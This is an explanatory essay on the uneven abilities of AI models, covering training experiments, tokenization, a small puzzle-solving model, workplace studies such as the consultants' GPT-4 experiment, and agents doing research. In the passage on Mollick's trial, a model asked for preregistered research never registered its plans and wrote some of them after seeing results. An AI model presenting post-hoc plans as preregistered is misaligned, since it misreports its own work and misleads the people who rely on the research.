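In 2025, Maggie Huan and colleagues compared more than 20 open reasoning models and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics had gained little in other domains. They then trained two copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. One copy learnt to imitate worked solutions, and the other received rewards for correct answers. The rewarded copy also improved in other domains, whereas the imitating copy often lost general ability. Narrow training data did not by itself produce a narrow model. Karpathy's account therefore needs some qualification,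 because reinforcement learning on checkable answers can improve abilities well beyond the rewarded domain.

Training on one domain helps in some domains more than in others. Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues (2025) assembled 92,000 problems with checkable answers in mathematics, programming, science, logic, simulation and tables. Models improved in mathematics, programming and science even when the training problems came from other domains, but improved much in logic, simulation and tables only when trained on them directly. Cheng and colleagues attributed this to the models' earlier training text, which contained plenty of mathematics, programming and science but little of the other three.

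On that view, rewards mostly draw out what a model has already partly learnt. Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this when they rewarded a Qwen model's mathematical answers at random. Its score on a standard test rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when correct answers were rewarded. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the gain must have come from habits the model already had. Models from other families gained little or nothing.

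Reinforcement learning does not reliably teach a model to accept new rules. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two models trained this way, with 7 and 3 billion parameters. When the questions set rules contrary to fact, accuracy fell from 74.8 to 41.2 percent for the larger model and from 64.2 to 36.0 percent for the smaller one, because the models relied on what they had memorised. GPT-4 had the same fault in 2023, so reinforcement learning may not be the cause, but it did not correct the fault in these two models.

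All these training experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, and developers may now reward many kinds of work that nobody rewarded in 2025. The coding agents provide limited evidence about larger models. Sharma and Chopra argue that nobody has a commercial reason to train a model on Brainfuck, so GPT-5.4's near-perfect score presumably came from skills it had learnt on other languages.

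### How the input reaches the model

Before text reaches a language model, software cuts it into chunks called tokens and replaces each with a number. "Strawberry" might become two or three numbers, which don't show how many times the letter r occurs. The model has to learn each token's spelling from other text, such as discussions of spelling, and early chatbots were notoriously bad at counting letters.

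Arithmetic provides a cleaner test, because researchers can change the tokens without changing the sum. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received long numbers in groups of up to three digits, starting from the left. The sum 7250418 + 5361207 = 12611625 then looks like this:

725|041|8 + 536|120|7 = 126|116|25

The groups do not line up, since the answer has one digit more than the numbers above it. With commas, the same sum becomes:

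7|250|418 + 5|361|207 = 12|611|625

In 2024 Aaditya Singh and DJ Strouse found that GPT-3.5 added numbers much more accurately when they were written with commas. Commas split the digits into groups of three from the right, so each group in the answer is the sum of the groups in the same position, plus any carry. The model and the arithmetic were the same with and without commas, so the grouping of the digits must have caused many of the errors.

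Tokens do not explain every strange failure. Sharma and Chopra tested five models on Whitespace, a language whose programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and all five scored zero. They considered whether awkward tokens were the cause and rejected that explanation. Three of the six coding agents later solved every Whitespace problem, though an agent with Python can have a program print the awkward characters for it.

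Pictures pose a similar problem. In Haznitrama and colleagues' box search, GPT-5 did far better once it had a written description of the picture, which suggests that it had trouble seeing the picture rather than planning the search. In 2024 Pooyan Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues found that several leading models often could not tell whether two circles overlapped or how many times two lines crossed. In the open models they examined, the part that processes images had recorded enough detail to answer, but the language part did not use it successfully, so missing visual detail is only part of the explanation.

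### Abilities that leave few traces in text

Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, propose a cause that is harder to test. Models learn from what people write and do, but much of the thinking behind it leaves no record. A published proof, for example, does not show when its author realised that an earlier approach was hopeless. Mineault and colleagues expect models to be weak at abilities that leave little record, including monitoring one's own thinking, changing strategy, reading other people's feelings and learning throughout life.

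In one example, researchers asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to write an app for practising chess endgames. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code, but the apps often included illegal positions. The code loaded a chess library that could have checked the positions, and a novice programmer would at least have tried out the finished app.

They also looked at how success declines as tasks get longer. If a model has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute, the task length at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time is 0.32 times (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5) the length at which it succeeds half the time. This ratio is about 0.2 for leading models since GPT-4 and 0.04 for people. A lower ratio means that success declines more slowly on long tasks. Assuming a simple curve for that decline, these models would complete about 16 percent of tasks four times as long as their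 own 50 percent length, and people would complete about 32 percent of tasks four times as long as theirs.

Mineault and colleagues attribute the difference to people's ability to notice mistakes and recover from them. Another possible explanation is that long tasks vary a great deal in how well they suit each person's expertise. Some people would then fail early and others would finish, which would also make success decline slowly as tasks get longer. The same low ratio implies worse results on short tasks for a given 50 percent length, which is an odd consequence of better self-monitoring.

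The coding agents are evidence against the broadest version of the proposal. After its Brainfuck program failed, Opus 4.6 wrote a generator instead, without being told to change strategy. Models can apparently acquire some of this ability from current methods, perhaps because agents are rewarded for finishing long tasks.

Lifelong learning is a clearer gap. A model's settings normally stay fixed after release, so whatever it works out in one conversation is lost in the next unless someone stores it. This follows from the design, so it needs no experiment to establish it. Stored notes help somewhat, and the coding agents kept useful files from one problem to the next within a session. But Sonnet 4.6 did not benefit from written advice, which suggests that written lessons can be a poor substitute for learning.

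Mineault and colleagues want to train models on new kinds of data, such as eye movements, recordings of people thinking aloud, and brain activity. They cite small studies in which brain data improved models. The proposal remains a reasonable conjecture until someone trains otherwise identical models with and without such data and tests them on the abilities in question.

### A small model whose training data is known

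Nobody outside the companies that build leading models knows exactly what those models were trained on. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, avoided this problem by training a small model himself. He trained it only on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order.

Bhatia wrote each puzzle and its solution as a sentence. The first 16 tokens gave the starting position, each later token named the tile to move, and a full stop marked the end. He picked a million random positions, solved each with an ordinary algorithm, and trained a GPT, the same general type of network that ChatGPT uses, to predict the next token in those solutions.

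The trained model solved 99.9 percent of new random puzzles. In 2,996 of 3,000 cases, it made exactly the moves the algorithm would have made. It had not memorised these moves, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion positions and only a ten-millionth of them began a sentence in its training data.

Bhatia then gave the model a puzzle one move from completion. It made a few moves, tried to slide a tile that could not move, and lost. It also lost when the puzzle was already solved and it only needed to write a full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97 percent.

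The cause is that he chose the positions at random, which made easy puzzles extremely unusual inputs for the model. Only about one random position in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a set of a million puzzles would include such a position only about a third of the time.

Yet every solution in the training data includes a position one move from the end. The model had therefore been trained on such positions a million times, but always after a long series of moves and never as a starting grid. Its ability to finish a puzzle depended on how it had reached the last move. A person who can solve a puzzle in 80 moves can also make the last move when someone else has made the first 79.

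The model is tiny, was trained only on this puzzle and cannot reason step by step before answering, so its mistakes don't indicate which tasks a large model would fail. But the experiment does show that a model can solve hard problems almost perfectly and still fail easy ones, purely because of the choice of training examples.

### Which gaps more training should close

"More training" can mean more of the same data or data chosen to fill a gap, and the two are very different in Bhatia's puzzle. Ten million more random positions would include only about three within 20 moves of the solution. A short program could quickly produce thousands of these easy positions by starting from the solved grid and making a few random moves.

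| Proposed cause | Strength of the evidence | Would more training remove the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Rare answers and tasks | Strong: experiments changed the answer or rule and kept the method | Yes for any case that developers cover, but other rare cases will remain |
| Misleading details | Strong for the effect, weaker for why it arises | Possibly, if training includes cases where the detail matters and cases where it does not |
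| Rewards only for checkable answers | Good in small models, circumstantial in leading ones | Partly, depending on how far the benefits spread |
| Tokens that hide letters and digits | Strong for arithmetic in older models | Largely, though changing the tokens is more direct |
| Weak use of images | Good for particular visual tasks | Probably, with suitable pictures |
| No learning after release | Certain, because it is part of the design | No: the system has to store what it learns |
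| Thinking that leaves no record | Plausible but untested | Not with more ordinary text, but perhaps with new kinds of data |

The account based on rewards makes the most distinctive prediction. Further training with checkable rewards should widen the gap between mathematics and, say, career advice if the benefits are limited to similar tasks. If the benefits spread as widely as in Huan and colleagues' experiment, both should improve. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest an intermediate outcome, in which the domains that improve are those with plenty of training text.

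Rare cases are the hardest to eliminate in a different sense. Each one is easy to fix once somebody has found it, but there is no end to the unusual things people may ask for. Developers would not need to find these cases first if a model could learn new tasks as efficiently as a person, but none of these experiments shows that more examples alone will produce such a model.

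## Studies of AI at work

An AI model's unevenness would cause few problems if people always knew which tasks it could handle, because they could do the rest themselves. Studies of AI at work show how well people choose which tasks to give a model, and what happens when a job mixes tasks it does well with tasks it does badly.

### The consultants' experiment

In their 2023 paper *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested whether the same tool could help with one piece of work and harm another. Their experiment involved 758 people at the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group. It used GPT-4, which is now obsolete, so the size of the effects is mainly of historical interest, but the design is still a good model for testing newer systems.

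The researchers gave 385 of the consultants 18 short tasks about inventing and launching a new shoe, from thinking up ideas to writing a press release. The other 373 had to recommend which of a clothing company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The researchers chose this problem because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer.

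Within each set of tasks, the researchers randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some guidance on prompting it. The consultants who used AI were therefore not systematically cleverer or keener than the others, as they might have been if they had volunteered.

The consultants with AI finished 12.2 percent more of the shoe tasks, worked 25.1 percent faster and produced work of roughly 32 percent higher quality, according to Tech Trenches' *If AI Writes It and Nobody Reads It, What's Your Job?*. On the brand problem, 84.5 percent of those without AI got the right answer, compared with 70.6 percent of those with GPT-4 and 60.0 percent of those who also had guidance. The guidance may have made people rely on GPT-4 more, but the experiment could not confirm this.

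Some consultants accepted GPT-4's wrong answer to the brand problem, even though most could have found the right one unaided. An employer might reasonably have expected them to ignore bad advice and do as well as the group without AI. A benchmark could have shown that GPT-4 got the problem wrong, but not that consultants would accept its answer.

The researchers picked one set of tasks to suit GPT-4 and one problem it would get wrong, so the experiment does not show how often AI harms people's work. The gains and losses are also on different scales, so subtracting one from the other would not give an overall effect. Graders rated the quality of people's work on the shoe tasks, while the brand problem had a right answer.

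### Knowing the average but not where the errors are

The economist Joshua Gans told The Straits Times that every technology is good at some things and bad at others, but "with AI, we don't know which is which" (*How can we tell good AI from bad?*). In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) works out what this means for someone deciding whether to use AI.

An AI system has been compared to a bridge. The pylons are the things the system knows, and between them it has to guess. Suppose half of the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge covers 20 percent of the distance on short spans and 80 percent on long ones. Averaged over the distance walked, the span underfoot is therefore 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres long.

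In the mathematical version, tasks lie along a line, and the right answer drifts at random from one task to the next. The system knows the answers at scattered points and draws straight lines between them. For a task at a distance a from the nearest known point on one side and b from the nearest on the other, the expected squared error is:

error = a × b / (a + b)

The error is greatest halfway between two known points, and it averages L/6 across the gap when the points are a distance L apart. Using the system gives a benefit of 1 − error/q, compared with 0 for not using it. The parameter q is high when mistakes do little harm or are easy to spot.

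Suppose q is 1. The average error is 0.33 on the short spans and 1.33 on the long ones, so the benefits are 0.67 and −0.33. Someone who uses the system for everything gets 0.2 × 0.67 − 0.8 × 0.33 = −0.13, and would do better without it. Calculating from the average span of 5 metres would instead give a benefit of 1 − 5/6 = 0.17. Someone who can tell the spans apart can use the system only on the short ones and gain 0.13.

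Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres. In this example, even the longer spans are now worth using, so knowing which spans are longer no longer helps. Knowing where a system fails is most useful while the system is too unreliable to use for everything. People usually have to learn where it fails by using it, and Gans shows that they learn slowly when tasks differ in many ways or when reliability changes abruptly between similar tasks.

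The bridge example is less convincing as a criticism of benchmarks. It compares the user's experience with an average that counts each span once, but a benchmark that sampled tasks as users do would also give 6.8 metres. Developers also have good reason to concentrate on the tasks people do most, so users may encounter a system's weaknesses less often than the example predicts.

### When a firm's work differs from the benchmark

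A second paper, *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), allows for both possibilities. It shows that an organisation will lose more than a benchmark suggests if and only if it uses the system most for the tasks the system handles worst.

Suppose a benchmark gives equal weight to three tasks, and two firms use the same system for them in different proportions:

| Task | Error rate | Weight in the benchmark | Share of an accountancy firm's use | Share of a publisher's use |
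|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 2% | one third | 10% | 70% |
| Drafting letters | 5% | one third | 20% | 20% |
| Matching invoices to payments | 29% | one third | 70% | 10% |
| Average error rate | | 12% | 21.5% | 5.3% |

The error rate for the accountants is 0.1 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.7 × 29 = 21.5 percent, nearly twice the benchmark's figure. The rate for the publisher is less than half the benchmark's. A rival system with a 14 percent error rate on every task would score worse on the benchmark but cut the accountants' errors by about a third.

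The firm can also use its own figures to judge which improvements are worth paying for. Reducing the error rate on invoices by 10 points would lower the benchmark's average error rate by 3.3 points and the accountants' average by 7. Gans recommends that providers report performance by category so that each organisation can apply its own weights. The jaggedness index could not replace those figures, because it does not show which tasks a system does badly.

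Firms can reweight only the tasks that somebody has tested. According to *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*, the broadest benchmark for AI agents, GDPval, covers 47.8 percent of work activities, and the benchmarks in the comparison cover 56.5 percent combined. An organisation whose work is mostly not covered by these benchmarks would have to run its own tests.

### How one weak step limits a whole job

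Averages are even less informative when a job is a chain of steps that all have to succeed. Suppose a system does each of nine steps correctly 99 percent of the time and a tenth step 50 percent of the time. If failures are independent, the job succeeds with probability 0.99⁹ × 0.5 ≈ 0.46, although the average success rate per step is 94 percent. Making the nine good steps perfect would raise the job's success rate only to 50 percent.

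Checking the weak step and trying again can do much more, depending on how good the check is and whether a new attempt has a real chance of succeeding:

| What happens at the weak step | Whole job succeeds |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 46% |
| A perfect check and up to two attempts | 69% |
| A perfect check and up to five attempts | 88% |
| Unlimited attempts, but the check misses one bad result in five | 76% |
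| Unlimited attempts, but the system always fails on the same half of cases | 46% |

In the last row, the check still stops bad work from reaching a customer, but it cannot complete the job, so someone who can do the step has to take over. If that person succeeds 99 percent of the time, the whole job succeeds about 90 percent of the time. Organisations get the same advantage from dividing work among specialists.

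A better model can have the same effect. Raising the weak step from 50 to 99 percent increases the average success rate per step by only 5 points but nearly doubles the success rate of the whole job. Mollick (2025), in *The Shape of AI*, argues that removing such a bottleneck can suddenly make whole categories of work possible. He adds that some bottlenecks are unrelated to the AI's abilities. For instance, drugs designed faster with AI still have to go through clinical trials.

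The tasks that AI leaves to people may also become more valuable. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans discusses a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, everyone will do the other 10 percent. For example, a lawyer who no longer has to review routine documents can spend more time working out what a client wants.

Checking the AI's work also takes time. Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes, and they have to do it from scratch whenever the AI's version is bad. If checking takes 15 minutes, using AI saves time as long as fewer than 75 percent of its attempts are bad. If checking takes 50 minutes, the limit is about 17 percent.

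Checking AI output often falls to someone other than the person who used the AI. Tech Trenches describes a 2025 survey of 1,150 American desk workers, 40 percent of whom said they had received AI-generated work in the past month that looked finished but was of little use. They estimated that each case took them nearly two hours to deal with. These figures are only a rough guide, because they rely on workers' recollections and one of the organisations behind the survey sells coaching to employers.

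### Agents as researchers

Research is an especially hard test of checking and retrying, because nobody can write a program that recognises a good paper. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an AI agent and asked researchers who had written the original papers to review what it wrote. The agents could not look up the original findings, and the reviewers had already spent months on the same problem.

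One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model learnt from. The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and further credit for experiments.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The agents did better than the team had predicted, since nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

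The reviewers nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' opening ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early ones. But the agents tested those ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and gave them up too soon. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. The other tried a few ways of detecting changed data, failed, and concluded that no such method could work, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

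Copies of the model repeatedly reviewed the agents' drafts, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed better data or a new approach. Both stopped with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, though more attempts of the same kind would probably not have helped. The quality of the automatic reviewers is also unclear, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate on two bad papers.

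Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software. This agent improved on the earlier one by finding data that had changed in the real world, but it made most of the same mistakes. It also spent its whole budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, so it had little left for testing its best idea or writing the paper.

Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. No human team attempted the questions in six days, so the study cannot show how much better people would have done. Several of the study's leaders acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They published their reviews and much of the agents' output so that others could check their judgement.

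In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, a similar agent built and released an iPhone app on its own. One would expect this contrast if training with verifiable rewards improves engineering more than judgement, but neither experiment varied the training, so they cannot confirm the cause.

### One user's trial of a newer model

Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the consultants' study, reported similar problems with Claude Fable 5.2 in One Useful Thing in November 2026. His account is one experienced user's observation. He chose the tasks, judged most of the results himself and had no comparison group.

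Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, asked the model to turn a small keyboard with a knob and a few lights into a games console, and it wrote six games that worked on the first try. When he asked it to launch a business, it evaluated 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment salespeople which parks and water projects local governments were planning. He would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had produced the plan. He stopped before the model could run the business, so he didn't test the harder part of the task.

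The faults Mollick found were mostly in taste and judgement. When he complained that the model's website about a famous literature course was dull, it produced a childish game in which visitors had to ring bells. The model could correct such problems within minutes once he pointed them out, but it did not find them itself. Mollick was unsure whether the cause was the model's taste or his own instructions.

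Some of the faults were more basic. He had asked for a research paper with a preregistered plan, one registered before the researcher sees the results, but the model never registered its plans and wrote some of them after seeing earlier results. The paper estimates that new company registrations in Colorado rose about 17 percent when the state cut its filing fee from $50 to $1. No person has fully checked the analysis, so it may still contain errors.

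Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, found Mollick's demonstration in One Useful Thing convincing. But he was trusting Mollick to be honest, because the model cost too much for him to test the claims himself.

### When tools, users and tasks change together

Comparing the consultants of 2023 with Mollick in 2026 suggests that AI's weaknesses may have moved from wrong answers to poor taste, but the user and the work changed along with the model. Mollick has years of practice using AI and mostly set open-ended projects, while the consultants' brand problem had a right answer.

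Benchmarks give every model the same questions, but they usually leave out the person who decides when to use the model and whether to believe it. Field studies include that person, the time spent on checking, and the firm's own mix of tasks. But unless researchers control who uses which tool for what, they cannot tell which of these caused a good or bad result.

People may even make a better model look worse by giving it harder work. Suppose an old model and a new one both succeed on 90 percent of routine tasks and 60 percent of hard ones. If hard tasks make up 20 percent of the old model's work and 80 percent of the new model's, the old model will succeed on 84 percent of its tasks overall and the new one on 66 percent. The new model could be considerably better at both kinds of task and still have a lower overall success rate.

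The same problem affects comparisons of code written with and without AI agents. LinearB, a company that sells software for tracking programmers' work, examined 8.1 million proposed changes to code. According to Tech Trenches, developers accepted 32.7 percent of the AI-generated changes within 30 days, compared with 84.4 percent of the manual ones. The AI's code may have been worse, but people may also have used AI for different kinds of change, or put less effort into changes that were easy to make.

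Researchers could separate these explanations by drawing real tasks from a firm's records and assigning them at random to people with different tools. Comparing two models, two levels of experience and two kinds of task would take eight groups. If the study had as many participants as the consultants' experiment, each group would have about 95 people. Such studies are expensive and slow. The consultants' experiment appeared as a working paper in September 2023, and the peer-reviewed journal *Organization Science* published it in March 2026, according to D3 at Harvard (2026). By then, several generations of models had replaced GPT-4.
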